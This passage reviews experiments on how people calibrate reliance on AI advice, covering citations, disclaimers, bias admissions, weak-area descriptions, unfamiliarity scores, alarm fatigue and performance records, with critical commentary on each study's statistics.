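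The reassuring effect of sources is much easier to see in the ratings. Participants rated how well Theta had justified each answer from 1 to 7. Wrong answers averaged about 4.2 without links, 4.9 with unopened links and 4.1 with opened ones, so links made wrong answers look better supported only when participants left them unopened. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding sources also raised participants' average confidence in their own final answer from 4.9 to 5.4, although most of those final answers were still wrong.

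Participants described both uses of sources in their comments. Forty-five wrote that they had rejected Theta's answer when the sources contradicted it. Others said that links made an answer more credible, and 29 said that they had disagreed with Theta because its answer had none. Kim and colleagues had assigned the links at random, so a missing link was no sign that an answer was wrong, and disagreeing for that reason did not help participants.

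People also did not check wrong answers more often than right ones. When answers came without an explanation, they opened links for 28.2% of right answers and 27.9% of wrong ones. When Theta was wrong, even people who opened the links still gave the wrong answer in 63% of cases. Kim and colleagues had found the sources to be real, relevant and mostly accurate, but a relevant page is little help to a reader who misses the key figure in it.

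How often people check probably depends on the setting as well. Before the experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT while thinking aloud on video calls, and the participants clicked on sources 63.8% of the time. They reached the right answer despite a wrong one from ChatGPT 11 times, and in seven of those cases they had checked sources. But they knew a researcher was watching, and many had asked for sources only after seeing a suggestion to do so.

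#### Irrelevant citations

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested how citations unrelated to the answer affect trust. Their 303 online participants each typed in ten questions of their own and rated their trust in ChatGPT's answers from 1 to 10. The answers had zero, one or five citations. For nearly half of the participants who saw citations, the links came from searches for other participants' questions.

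The software ran a web search on ChatGPT's finished answer and attached the top results as citations. These could show a reader where to find related information, but even the relevant ones were not strictly provenance, because the model had not used them to write the answer.

Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant. Participants could see a citation's web address by moving the mouse over its number, which Ding and colleagues counted as checking. Participants checked citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or just under 10%, although 42% of participants did so at least once. Citations therefore raised trust even though participants rarely looked at the addresses, which is strong evidence that seeing citations reassured them.

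Ding and colleagues conclude that citations raised trust even when they were random, but their evidence for this is weaker. In their statistical model, citations added 0.39 points to trust and making them random took away 0.27, which leaves random citations about 0.13 points ahead of none. They did not test that difference directly. They compared answers without citations only to answers whose random citations someone had checked. Trust averaged 7.73 without citations and 7.55 with checked random ones, which was not a significant difference.

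The penalty for random citations is hard to explain. They looked the same as relevant ones until someone moved the mouse over them. If people checked the citations for about a tenth of the answers, each of those answers would have had to lose nearly three points to lower the average by 0.27. They scored only about 0.6 below the average for all answers with citations. Participants also did not trust later answers significantly less after checking a random citation. Part of the penalty may therefore be a chance difference between the groups. The analysis also treated each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes all of these differences look more certain than they are.

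Participants who checked a citation tended to trust the answer less. Ding and colleagues interpret this through the philosopher Annette Baier's account of trust, in which trusting someone means not monitoring them. On this reading, people check citations when they already doubt the answer. If so, citations are limited because people are least likely to check a wrong answer that sounds convincing. However, the data cannot establish that doubt came first, since seeing an unhelpful web address could also have lowered trust.

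Nobody scored the answers in this experiment as right or wrong, so it cannot show whether citations led people to accept more bad advice. Together with Kim and colleagues' results, though, it suggests that a source's relevance matters more for checking an answer than for reassuring the reader. An irrelevant source looks the same as a good one until someone opens it and finds nothing to check the answer against. All the sources in Kim and colleagues' experiment were real and relevant, so its results probably reflect close to the best case for citations. Kim and colleagues refer to earlier research in which popular AI search engines frequently made statements that their cited sources did not support.

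### Evidence that is quick to check

Opening a link takes time, and the reader may not find anything useful. Some evidence is much easier to use because it is already in front of them.

Kim and colleagues had not planned to test contradictory explanations, but three of their 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Brazil was said to have more than two-thirds of South America's people, but its population was given as about 213 million out of 430 million, which is half. People agreed with 83.3% of the wrong answers that had consistent explanations and still agreed with 69.7% of those that had contradictory ones. This difference is suggestive at best, because the contradictions occurred on only three questions, which may have differed from the others in other ways.

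People with more expertise may make better use of such evidence. For *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) organized trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players, in nine teams, worked with 16 AI systems. In one part of the game, each team agreed on an answer, then saw answers from two AI teammates, each with a confidence score and an explanation, before giving its final answer. Across 1,440 such decisions, the teams' initial answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%.

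Teams of players working with AI teammates abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an AI's explanation cited specific clues from the question. The players already had the question, so they could check these clues in seconds. In one round, one AI teammate agreed with the players' answer and reported 95% confidence, while the other gave a different answer with 80% confidence. The players switched to the second AI's answer, which was correct, because its explanation drew on the text of the question.

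Gor and colleagues do not claim that the citations caused the switching, because they did not assign explanations at random. Systems that cite clues well may also be better at answering, or may cite well mainly on easier questions. One of the researchers also reviewed video of the matches and noted why teams revised their answers. Agreement between the two AI teammates accounted for 54.8% of the decisions, the players' own knowledge for 35.0% and the explanations for only 4.4%.

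Even these players responded partly to the appearance of evidence. Gor and colleagues compared the features that predicted whether an AI's answer was right with those that predicted whether players would choose it. The best predictors of a right answer included how well the explanation showed an understanding of the question and how coherent its reasoning was, as judged by a language model. Surface features, such as whether the explanation contained quotations or shared words with the question, better predicted players' choices. Only grounding in evidence was near the top of both lists. A quotation from the question can help players check an answer or simply make it look well supported, and teams seem to have used quotations in both ways.

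Players in the tournament also made some decisions without any evidence to inspect. Before a question, a team could mute an AI teammate to stop it from answering on its own. The AI's recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether a team muted it. Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting than they would have with their AI teammates left active. They gained 79% of the points that perfect foresight would have gained them, but 73% of the mutings came later than ideal. The players could therefore manage an AI fairly well from its record alone, although they usually muted it only after it had lost them some points.

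#### The inputs behind one output

A display of the inputs behind a medical score or a sensor alarm could work much like the clues in the trivia questions. It would point to facts about the case, which the operator might be able to judge at a glance. None of the experiments described here varied which sensor had supplied a reading, how old it was or whether other readings were missing, so they provide only indirect evidence about this kind of display.

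The experiments suggest that source information should appear where operators can see it without opening a link. Most of Kim and colleagues' participants never opened one, even though they had no patients waiting. If the age of a blood test matters to a sepsis score, showing that age beside the score is probably safer than putting it on a page that a nurse has to open. Clinicians may also not check the sources of AI summaries of medical charts if they have to click on a statement to see the record behind it.

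Seeing the inputs could still give operators false confidence. A time stamp from two minutes ago is good evidence that a reading is fresh, but an operator could easily take it as a sign that the whole output is sound, when the model may be wrong for another reason. An old time stamp is useful only to someone who knows how quickly that measurement goes out of date. Software could make that judgment by marking a value as too old to use, much as Erlei and colleagues' label told people which systems had poor data. Operators would then have less to interpret, but they would depend on the designers to choose the right cutoff for each measurement.

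## Experiments on stating limits and flagging unfamiliar cases

A limitation statement gives people a conclusion about whether an output is likely to be wrong, which they would have to work out for themselves from a display of data. The statement may cover every output, one class of cases or only the case on the screen.

A fixed statement of a system's limits, like an overall accuracy figure, cannot by itself show which advice is wrong, because it is the same for every case. It can make people check more carefully, or make them less willing to follow any advice. Statements about particular cases should therefore work better, and the evidence weakly supports this. More surprisingly, admitting a weakness sometimes made people trust the system more.

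### Explaining limits before people start

Ventura and colleagues tested the effect of telling people about a system's limits during onboarding, before they see any of its advice. Their 418 participants, a representative UK sample, each looked at an AI's predictions for 15 images of skin lesions. Each image came with a melanoma score from 0 to 100, a reliability score for how familiar the case was to the model, and a map of the pixels that most influenced the prediction. Participants used sliders to rate their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy. The 10% who best estimated the AI's accuracy over the 15 cases could earn a bonus.

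All participants first learned the warning signs of skin cancer and how to read the display. The next step differed between five groups, as the table shows. The ratings combine trust and trustworthiness, which participants scored almost identically.

| What the group saw before starting | Average trust rating out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No example predictions | 66.8 |
| Two confident predictions | 69.8 |
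| Two unconfident predictions | 71.3 |
| One of each | 71.2 |
| One of each, and a demonstration of the AI's limits | 73.1 |

The demonstration showed that rotating, blurring or brightening a picture of a lesion could change the AI's prediction a lot. This is a serious weakness in a medical tool, because two photographs of the same mole could get different results. Yet the group that saw the demonstration gave the highest ratings.

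Only the gap between this group and the group with no examples was statistically significant, and the demonstration may not have caused it, because the two groups also differed in whether they had seen examples. People who saw the same kinds of example without the demonstration fell between the two groups and did not differ significantly from either. A longer and franker introduction may simply have made the system look more professional, much as some of Anik and Bunt's participants trusted a system more because it came with documentation.

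Ventura and colleagues then measured calibration as the distance between people's ratings and six benchmarks of the AI's performance, including its overall accuracy and its accuracy on the 15 cases each person saw. Compared with the group with no examples, the group that learned about the limits had significantly different calibration on three benchmarks for trust and four for estimated accuracy. Once the analysis allowed for people's general tendency to trust AI, the two groups did not differ on a 30-item questionnaire about trust in the system as a whole. The positive results need careful interpretation because, when the AI does better than people expected, anything that raises their ratings counts as better calibration on this measure.

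#### The cases people saw

Each participant saw one of five packages of 15 cases, and the AI did better on some packages than on others. On average, which package participants saw explained 30.6% of the variation in how far their trust was from the benchmarks, while the onboarding added only 3.2%. For estimated accuracy, the figures were 33.1% and 3.1%. Ventura and colleagues concluded that hands-on experience influenced people more than anything they learned beforehand.

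Some of that difference comes from how the distance is calculated. If everyone had rated every prediction 70, regardless of the case, their ratings would match the AI's accuracy for a package on which it was right 70% of the time and miss it by ten points for one on which it was right 80% of the time. The package would then explain all the variation, although nobody had learned anything from it. The raw trust ratings avoid this problem. The package explained 6.4% of the variation in those ratings, and the onboarding explained another 5.4%. So the cases did affect people's judgments, but on this evidence not much more than the onboarding did.

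The experiment found no evidence that calibration improved as people worked through the 15 cases, but it was not a good test of whether people can learn a system's limits from experience. Participants never found out which predictions were right, so they had little to learn from except the display. The statistical models meant to track calibration from case to case also failed to give reliable estimates. The experiment did not measure reliance either, because participants did not have to make a diagnosis.

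### Disclaimers on every answer

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, did measure decisions. They asked 400 US adults to answer two logic questions from the law school entrance test and to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographs of jars. Participants answered each question, read advice from a language model and answered again. The researchers had prepared the advice so that half of it was wrong on the logic questions.

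One group saw plain advice. Another saw the same advice with a fixed reminder that the model might not know the whole context, so the advice should be verified. For a third, the display highlighted words to which the model had assigned a low probability. A fourth got reasoning that pointed to an answer without stating it. The table covers the logic questions on which a participant's first answer differed from the advice. The last column divides the rate of switching to right advice by the rate of switching to wrong advice, so a figure of 1 would mean people could not tell right advice from wrong.

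| Form of advice | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| With the answer only implied | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

The disclaimer was the only addition that significantly improved the ratio. It was also the simplest and took people hardly any extra time. Highlighting and implied answers made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but apparently also less likely to follow right advice.

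The disclaimer probably improved discrimination on the logic questions by prompting people to check the advice. That would fit with the idea that a constant statement can't improve discrimination by itself. A logic question contains everything needed to test an answer, so someone who rereads it may find the flaw in the advice. A photograph of a jar gives much less to check, and the disclaimer did not significantly improve the ratio for the photographs, however strictly Bo and colleagues defined following the advice. People who saw the disclaimer just moved their estimates less towards the AI's number.

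The result for the logic questions is fragile. It rests on two questions, and the disclaimer did not significantly raise the share of correct final answers. Bo and colleagues also compared the ratio with that of plain advice 12 times, across the three additions and the different tasks and definitions. One in 20 such comparisons would reach the usual threshold by chance, and this one only just did, at p = 0.04.

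Also encouragingly, people who saw the disclaimer and switched to a wrong answer gained less confidence than those who switched to a right one. With highlighting, people's confidence rose more after bad decisions about the advice than after good ones. Highlighting also lowered participants' opinions of the AI's accuracy and helpfulness. This may be because the software highlighted improbable words, and a word can be improbable just because a true statement could be phrased in several ways. Participants knew the colors meant uncertainty, but not how the software chose which words to color.

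### Admitting possible bias

*Integrity-based Explanations for Fostering Appropriate Trust in AI Agents*, by Mehrotra, Centeio Jorge and colleagues (2024), describes an experiment in which an AI disclosed its weaknesses in different ways. The 160 participants estimated the calories in 15 plates of food from photographs. After each guess, they saw the AI's answer and explanation, said whether they thought the AI was better at judging that plate, and chose whether to submit their own answer or the AI's. They then learned the right answer. The AI was right on 11 of the 15.

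A baseline group got a short explanation with the source of the nutrition data and the calorie count. The other three groups got explanations more than twice as long, each opening with a declaration of principle:

- The "honesty" version stressed the AI's uncertainty, for example that it had little training data for one item on the plate.
- The "transparency" version described how the AI had reached its answer, such as by finding a similar dish.
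- The "fairness" version warned of possible bias. For a Madras curry, it explained that everyone who had labelled the ingredients came from a Western population and that none was listed as a chef.

Mehrotra and colleagues counted trust as appropriate when participants correctly judged whether they or the AI was better at that plate and chose accordingly. This happened in 55% of rounds with the bias warning, compared with 42% at baseline, 43% with the honesty version and 41% with the transparency version. Admitting a weakness seems to have produced a large gain.

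The gain is much smaller when measured by whether people made the right choice. A choice was right if the chosen party was at least as close to the true number as the other. Participants often thought one party was better and then chose the other, which sometimes worked out well. The table separates those rounds.

| Share of rounds | Baseline | Honesty | Transparency | Bias warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
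| Right choice, in line with belief | 41.8% | 43.3% | 41.0% | 55.2% |
| Right choice, against belief | 32.7% | 28.5% | 30.2% | 21.8% |
| All right choices | 74.5% | 71.8% | 71.2% | 77.0% |

With the bias warning, people made the right choice in only 2.5 percentage points more rounds than at baseline, which could easily be chance. Most of the improvement came from people acting on what they said they believed. That consistency may have some value, but it doesn't make operators safer if their choices stay the same.

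Mehrotra and colleagues noted that the bias warning had worked by raising trust in the AI. The share of rounds in which participants wrongly chose the AI, believing it was better, rose from 5.0% to 8.8%, while the share with the opposite error fell from 12.3% to 8.8%. Neither change was significant. One participant reasoned that if the AI said its dataset was biased, this was probably true and made the AI more trustworthy.

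The honesty version had a similar side effect. Participants in that group rated their trust about eight points higher on a 100-point scale than the baseline group, but were no better at judging when to rely on the AI. One said they trusted the AI because it kept talking about being honest and seemed to be. Candor is weaker evidence of reliability in software than in a person who risks something by being candid, because a designer can add a candid sentence to any output, including a wrong one.

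### Describing where the AI is weak

A statement about one class of cases gives people something more definite to act on. Repairing a model's known weaknesses often requires new training data that are expensive or hard to find, and fixing one failure can cause others. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, therefore proposed showing users what developers had learned about a model's weak areas while the developers worked on fixing them.

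They tested the idea with 225 online workers on three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, labelling satellite images and identifying birds. In each task, one group worked alone, another saw an AI's answer, and a third saw the AI's answer plus a description of its weakness whenever a case was of a type the AI often got wrong. Workers in the third group might read that the AI was right on 20% of cases of this type, or that it confused two kinds of bird 80% of the time.

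The AI was simulated, so the researchers could decide where it failed. Of each participant's 30 cases, 20 were ordinary, and the AI got 19 right. The other ten came from two weak areas, such as reviews with fewer than 50 words and reviews with more than three exclamation marks. The AI got two out of five right in one area and one out of five in the other. The descriptions therefore covered seven of the AI's eight mistakes and only three of its 22 right answers. Descriptions that separate mistakes from right answers this well are rare in practice, so the experiment shows what they can do under favorable conditions.

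People given both the AI and the descriptions were more accurate than people working alone, by roughly 14 percentage points on the reviews and eight on the birds. There was no significant difference on the satellite images, where people working alone were already right about 90% of the time. Adding descriptions to the AI did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the three tasks. But each group had only about 25 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

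The description helped most clearly with two woodpecker species that the AI usually confused. People who saw only the AI's answer did worse on these birds than people working alone, because they followed its mistakes. People who also saw the description did about as well as those working alone. Participants could tell the birds apart, and the description gave them a reason to use their own judgment, as a limitation statement should.

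On the fake reviews, the descriptions had no detectable effect in either weak area. People are poor at spotting fake reviews, so knowing that the AI was unreliable did not give them a better answer. Participants could have reversed the AI's verdict, which, with only two possible answers, would have been right 60% of the time in one area and 80% in the other. Few seem to have done this, perhaps because it is strange to rely on advice being wrong.

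Cabrera and colleagues also found signs that people followed the AI more on cases that had no description. They considered this a second benefit, because the AI was right on 95% of those cases. The evidence is only suggestive, since people who saw the descriptions did not do significantly better on those cases than people who saw only the AI's answer. But people who see warnings on some outputs may plausibly read the absence of a warning as approval, which would make it harder for them to catch mistakes in areas where the developers have not discovered a problem.

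Average ratings of trust, helpfulness and willingness to use the AI again did not differ significantly between people who saw the descriptions and people who saw only the AI's answers. These ratings alone would not have revealed the descriptions' effect in the woodpecker cases.

#### Finding the weak areas automatically

Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, used software to find a model's weak areas instead of relying on developers to notice them. Their model predicted from census data whether a person in California earned more than $80,000 a year, and it was right 80% of the time. To find where it went wrong, they trained another model on its mistakes:

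1. They ran the income model on the people in its training data and marked each prediction right or wrong.
2. Because 90% of these predictions were right, they rebalanced the data so that half of the examples were mistakes.
3. They trained a decision tree, which is a branching series of simple questions, to predict from a person's details whether the income model would be wrong.
4. Each path through the questions ended in a group of similar people. The display showed how often the income model had been right about that group.

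A participant might see that the AI was right 80% of the time overall and 82.5% of the time for similar people. The second number changed from case to case and, unlike a confidence score, came from a record of the model's successes and failures.

The tree was only 66% accurate at predicting whether the income model was right, compared with 50% for guessing on balanced data. It was also trained on mistakes from familiar data, where the income model did better than it would on new people, so it may have missed some of the areas where new mistakes would occur.

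Behzad and colleagues then asked 272 people to classify 40 individuals each, after ten practice cases. One group had no AI, and the other four saw the AI's prediction with different amounts of information. Everyone learned after each decision whether they had been right. The AI was wrong on eight of the 40 cases. The researchers chose four of these because the displayed confidence or group accuracy was below 80%, which was a useful warning, and the other four because it was misleadingly high.

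The table gives each group's average score. The other columns show how the odds of following the AI changed compared with when participants saw only its prediction, so "× 2" means the odds doubled.

| What participants saw | Score | Following right advice | Following wrong advice with a low figure | Following wrong advice with a high figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | | | |
| Prediction only | 79.0% | × 1 | × 1 | × 1 |
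| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% | × 1.3 | × 1.4 | × 1.3 |
| Prediction and confidence score | 82.5% | × 2.1 | × 0.6 | × 2.8 |
| Prediction and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% | × 2.2 | × 0.6 | × 1.9 |

For the group that saw only the overall accuracy, the last two columns refer to the same cases without the changing figures. This group's odds of following the AI rose by about the same factor whether the advice was right or wrong, although the increases for wrong advice were not significant. Bayes' rule predicts this pattern for a number that never changes.

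Participants varied how much they followed the advice depending on the confidence score or the accuracy for similar people. Someone who would otherwise follow 80% of the wrong advice would follow about 70% of it when either figure was low. A misleadingly high confidence score would raise this to 92%, and a misleadingly high accuracy for similar people would raise it to 88%. Across all eight mistakes, these effects roughly cancelled out, and neither display significantly reduced over-reliance. Participants' scores improved because they followed more of the right advice.

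The gains were also small. Participants who saw confidence scores got 33 of the 40 cases right, compared with about 31 for people without the AI and 32 for the AI alone. Participants did significantly better with either display than without the AI, but they could have got about half of that benefit by accepting every prediction.

Behzad and colleagues suggest that showing a model's accuracy for similar people calibrated trust slightly better than showing its confidence. But the differences in how often people followed wrong advice were not significant, and confidence produced the higher average score. The experiment also did not test which number is more useful for finding mistakes. The researchers chose cases in which both numbers were above 80% or both were below it, so they compared two ways of presenting much the same signal. In real use the two numbers can diverge, especially when a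 model is confident about an unfamiliar case.

### Scoring one case for unfamiliarity

An out-of-distribution score is meant to catch exactly that situation by comparing the case with similar examples from the training data. The comparison usually relies on the model's internal representation. A neural network processes an image in layers, and each layer turns it into a long list of numbers. Images that the network treats as similar get similar lists, even if the original pictures differ in irrelevant ways, such as lighting. A simple version of the score works as follows:

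1. The software runs every training image through the network and stores the resulting lists of numbers.
2. It does the same with the new image and finds the stored lists closest to it, known as its nearest neighbors. It might use the closest 50.
3. It calculates the average distance to those neighbors.
4. It repeats the calculation for a separate set of ordinary images that the model did not train on, to establish which distances are normal.
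5. The new image's score is the percentage of those ordinary images that are at least as far from their neighbors as it is from its own.

For example, if 600 of 1,000 ordinary images are at least as far from their neighbors as the new image is from its own, the new image scores 60 and looks familiar. If only 20 are, it scores 2, and the software might warn the operator.

Ventura and colleagues displayed a reliability score from a related method, based on one that Papernot and McDaniel proposed in 2018. It checks whether the neighbors at several layers are consistent with one another, instead of only measuring their distance. Suppose the model predicts melanoma, and the software finds 50 neighbors at each of four layers. If 190 of the 200 neighbors are also melanomas, the prediction fits the training data well. If the neighbors are mostly harmless moles at some layers and mostly melanomas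 at others, the model is treating the image inconsistently, and the score should be low.

The two methods can disagree. If the nearest neighbors of a coffee stain photograph all happen to be melanomas, a check for agreement could miss a problem that distance would reveal. A lesion on the borderline between a mole and a melanoma may have mixed neighbors even though the model has seen many like it. A low agreement score can therefore mean either that the case is unfamiliar or that it is difficult. An operator might want to take a new photograph if the case is unfamiliar and ask for a second opinion if it is difficult.

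Neither kind of score measures whether the prediction is right. Models make mistakes on familiar cases too, and those wrong predictions would get reassuringly high scores.

The scale lets designers choose roughly how often the flag will appear on familiar cases. If the software flags every case that scores below 5 on the distance version, for example, it will flag about 5% of ordinary cases, by design. Designers can set this rate but not the share of unfamiliar cases the flag will catch, which depends on how well the network separates those cases from familiar ones. The 5% rate is also no longer guaranteed if the ordinary cases change. After a clinic buys a new camera, all of its images may score as unusual.

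#### Whether people use the score

The skin-lesion experiment showed this kind of reliability score to all five groups of lay users, so it could not isolate the score's effect. The case packages deliberately included conflicting information. In one, the melanoma score was 98 and the pixel map closely matched an expert's outline of the lesion, but the reliability score was only 11. People who understood the reliability score should have trusted that prediction much less than a similar one with a high reliability score. Ventura and colleagues left the analysis of such conflicts for future work.

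The income experiment offers indirect evidence. Its participants responded to a number that varied from case to case, so many would probably respond to an unfamiliarity score too. But they responded just as readily when the number was misleading. A score that made a confidently wrong prediction look reliable would therefore probably increase over-reliance on it.

When the score is low, people also need a better alternative to the AI's answer. The woodpecker result suggests that a flag can help people who can judge the case themselves, while the fake-review result suggests that it does little for people who can't. Lay users probably can't judge an unfamiliar skin lesion, so the useful response to a flag would be to see a doctor. An experiment that lets them choose only between the AI's answer and their own would miss much of the flag's benefit.

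### False alarms and habituation

A false alarm, meaning a warning about correct advice, can do harm immediately if the operator rejects the advice, or later if the operator learns to ignore warnings. The immediate harm can outweigh the benefit of flagging, as it did in the earlier numerical example once the flag marked about a quarter of the familiar cases.

The experiments provide little direct evidence of how often low figures or descriptions lead people to reject right advice. Behzad and colleagues separated wrong advice with low figures from wrong advice with high ones, but did not separate right advice this way. People followed right advice more often overall when they saw the figures, so any harm from low figures on right advice did not outweigh the benefit of high ones. That might change if low figures were more common. In the experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, the AI was right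 in three of the ten cases with a description, but the results do not show how often people overrode it in those three.

Bo and colleagues expect people to respond less to a disclaimer as they see it repeatedly, and suggest that a fixed warning may work best for new or occasional users. This gradual weakening is called habituation, or often alarm fatigue in hospitals, where staff stop reacting to constant alerts. The hypothesis is reasonable, but the study did not test it, and each participant saw the disclaimer only four times.

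The longest relevant record comes from the participants who saw descriptions of weak areas on ten of their 30 cases. Their accuracy rose during the session by about 0.6 percentage points per case on the fake reviews and 0.3 on the birds. The descriptions evidently remained useful for the 15 minutes, and people may have needed practice to use them. However, accuracy was measured across all 30 cases, so people could have paid less attention to the descriptions while getting better at the task. The descriptions were also usually warranted, since the AI was wrong on seven of the ten cases that had one, and habituation is more likely when most warnings are unnecessary.

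Real systems can produce far more warnings than these experiments did. COMPOSER, the sepsis model that can decline to give a score, labelled about 20% of hourly readings from patients without sepsis as indeterminate. In a unit with 20 such patients, that would be about 96 labels a day. A nurse would see more of them in one shift than any participant saw in total, and most would concern patients who did not have sepsis.

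Designers have proposed ways to keep warnings noticeable. Bo and colleagues suggest varying where disclaimers appear in a conversation, or showing them only when the error rate is particularly high. Cabrera and colleagues recommend describing only failures that are common or have serious consequences, and did so in their own displays. Neither group compared frequent warnings with rare ones.

Showing fewer warnings may also make operators more likely to assume that advice without a warning is safe. A system that warns only about its worst failures could therefore encourage over-reliance on the rest of its advice. Testing this would take far longer than a 15-minute session, because operators would have to see enough unflagged mistakes to learn that advice without a warning can still be wrong.

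## Experiments on showing how well the AI has performed

In experiments with students and online workers, people followed an AI more after seeing a good performance record than after seeing a bad one. A record of just 20 cases could influence them more than a figure from formal testing, which is often more weight than 20 cases deserve. There is little evidence that an overall record helps people tell which advice is wrong.

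### Spotting soldiers in photographs

Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, described three studies with students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. The students looked at photographs of terrain at Fort Sill, a nearby army post, and decided whether each one contained a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid also gave its answer. At first the students considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it, even when it was reliable.

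Explaining why the aid might make mistakes prevented this loss of trust. Students who knew the reason trusted and relied on the aid more, even when it did not deserve their trust.

The unwarranted rise in reliance suggests that the explanation mainly made the aid's errors seem excusable. General admissions of weakness sometimes raised trust in a similar way in the previous section's experiments. In principle, such an explanation could still help people tell the aid's correct verdicts from its errors. In some of the group's earlier experiments, the aid looked for contrasts that suggested a human shape, so someone who knew this could doubt its verdict on a picture full of dark bushes.

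*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a US Army report, describes the earlier experiments. Students saw about 200 slides for three-quarters of a second each. In one experiment, they read at the start that the aid was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, and they saw its verdict before giving their own. They erred on 27% of the slides the aid got wrong and 13% of those it got right. Over-reliance was more common than under-reliance, whichever accuracy figure they had read.

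In other experiments, students gave their own answers before seeing the aid's. At the end, they chose whether their own answers or the aid's would earn them cafeteria coupons on ten randomly chosen slides. Some had just learned how many errors they and the aid had made. Even among those who learned that the aid had made far fewer errors, 81% chose their own answers.

This is a striking failure of performance feedback, although the stakes were low. Each right answer earned 50 cents, so a student who was ten percentage points less accurate than the aid gave up about 50 cents in total by choosing their own answers. Some may have been willing to give up that much to rely on their own judgment.

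### Stated and observed accuracy

An AI's accuracy in tests can differ from its accuracy at work. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports three experiments on how people combine the two. Online workers read about real participants in speed-dating events and predicted whether each one wanted to see a particular date again. They then saw a model's prediction and could change their own.

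In the first experiment, 1,994 people made 40 predictions each. Some saw no accuracy figure, while others read that the model had been right on 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of a large set of other cases. Everyone saw the same predictions from the model. After 20 cases, participants saw their own accuracy and the model's, which was always 80%. They never learned which individual predictions were right.

Before that screen appeared, people who had read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more than the others did. Those who had read 60% or 70% behaved much like people who saw no figure. The stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's prediction after first disagreeing with it. After the feedback, it explained only 1.4%. A bonus of ten cents for each correct prediction made no significant difference.

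Agreement with the model rose in every group after the feedback, even among people who had read that the model was 95% accurate and then saw that it was 80% accurate. Yin and colleagues think that people were comparing the model's accuracy with their own rather than with the stated figure. Only 68 of the 1,994 people had been at least as accurate as the model.

To test this idea, they looked at participants whose own accuracy was between the model's stated accuracy and its observed accuracy of 80%. These participants tended to follow the model more after the feedback. Those who had been told it was 60% accurate switched to its prediction in 11 to 15 more of every 100 disagreements. The analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that people were rightly comparing the model's accuracy with their own. Many operators could not do this because they have never seen a measure of their own accuracy.

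The second experiment, with 757 people, used more extreme records. Participants read that the model's accuracy was 60% or 90%, then learned that it had been right on either 11 or all 20 of the first 20 cases. People who had read 90% still followed the model more than those who had read 60% when its record was perfect, but the stated accuracy made no significant difference when it had been right on only 11.

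The third experiment, with 1,042 people, complicates that result. This time the stated accuracy was either 50% or 90%, and the higher figure increased reliance even after people had seen the AI perform poorly. The observed record also affected reliance at both levels of stated accuracy. A poor record therefore probably weakens the influence of a stated figure without removing it.

#### How much weight 20 cases deserve

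A model that is right 90% of the time will get 16 or fewer of 20 cases right about 13% of the time, so a user who has read 90% and then sees 16 out of 20 has little reason to abandon the figure. The same model would get 11 or fewer right in only about one in 17,000 sets of 20 cases, so a user who sees that result should suspect that the stated figure does not apply to their cases.

The right weight also depends on whether the user's cases resemble those in the test. Yin and colleagues tested their models on 500 speed daters. If the new cases come from the same population, adding a record of 16 out of 20 to a test result of 450 out of 500 lowers the estimate only from 90% to 89.6%. But at a hospital whose patients are very different from those in the test, the 20 local cases might be the only directly relevant evidence. A display that gives both figures without describing the test population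 leaves the user guessing which to believe.

### Adding confidence scores

Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, repeated the speed-dating task with 1,224 people and added a confidence score to every prediction. The scores were all between 50% and 80% for half of the participants and between 80% and 100% for the other half. The stated accuracy was 60% or 90%, and the model got 11 or 19 of the first 20 cases right.

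The table shows the effects during the last 20 cases, after the feedback. Each number is the difference, in standard deviations, between the group with the higher figure and the group with the lower one. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

| What differed | Belief that predictions were right | Switching to the model's prediction | Trust rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence scores | 0.56 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
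| Stated accuracy | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.10 (uncertain) |
| Observed accuracy | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

Confidence scores had the largest effect on what people believed about the predictions but no clear effect on their behavior. Observed accuracy had by far the largest effect on behavior. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people treated accuracy as a fact and confidence as only an estimate. Participants rated their belief on the same scale as the confidence score, so they may simply have based their ratings on that score.

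Confidence scores may still be useful when people also see a track record. The experiment compared people who saw only high scores with people who saw only low ones, so it did not test whether the same person follows the AI more on cases where its confidence is high, which is what matters for discrimination. In the income experiment by Behzad and colleagues, scores that varied more widely from case to case did affect which advice people followed.

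The scores in the dating task were also not very informative. Confidence was clearly related to accuracy for only one of the four models, so participants who ignored the scores may not have lost much.

### Agreement as a substitute for feedback

Many operators get no performance feedback. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) found that without it, people judge a model partly by how often it agrees with them, particularly on cases where they feel confident. This effect changes once people see the model's overall performance.

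An operator's agreement with an AI can be very weak evidence that the AI is accurate. Suppose an operator is right on 70% of yes-or-no decisions and makes errors unrelated to the AI's. An AI that is right 80% of the time will agree with the operator on 62% of cases, because both are right on 56% and both are wrong on 6%. An AI that is right 60% of the time will agree on 54%. The 20-point difference in accuracy therefore produces an eight-point difference in agreement, which would take hundreds of cases to detect reliably.

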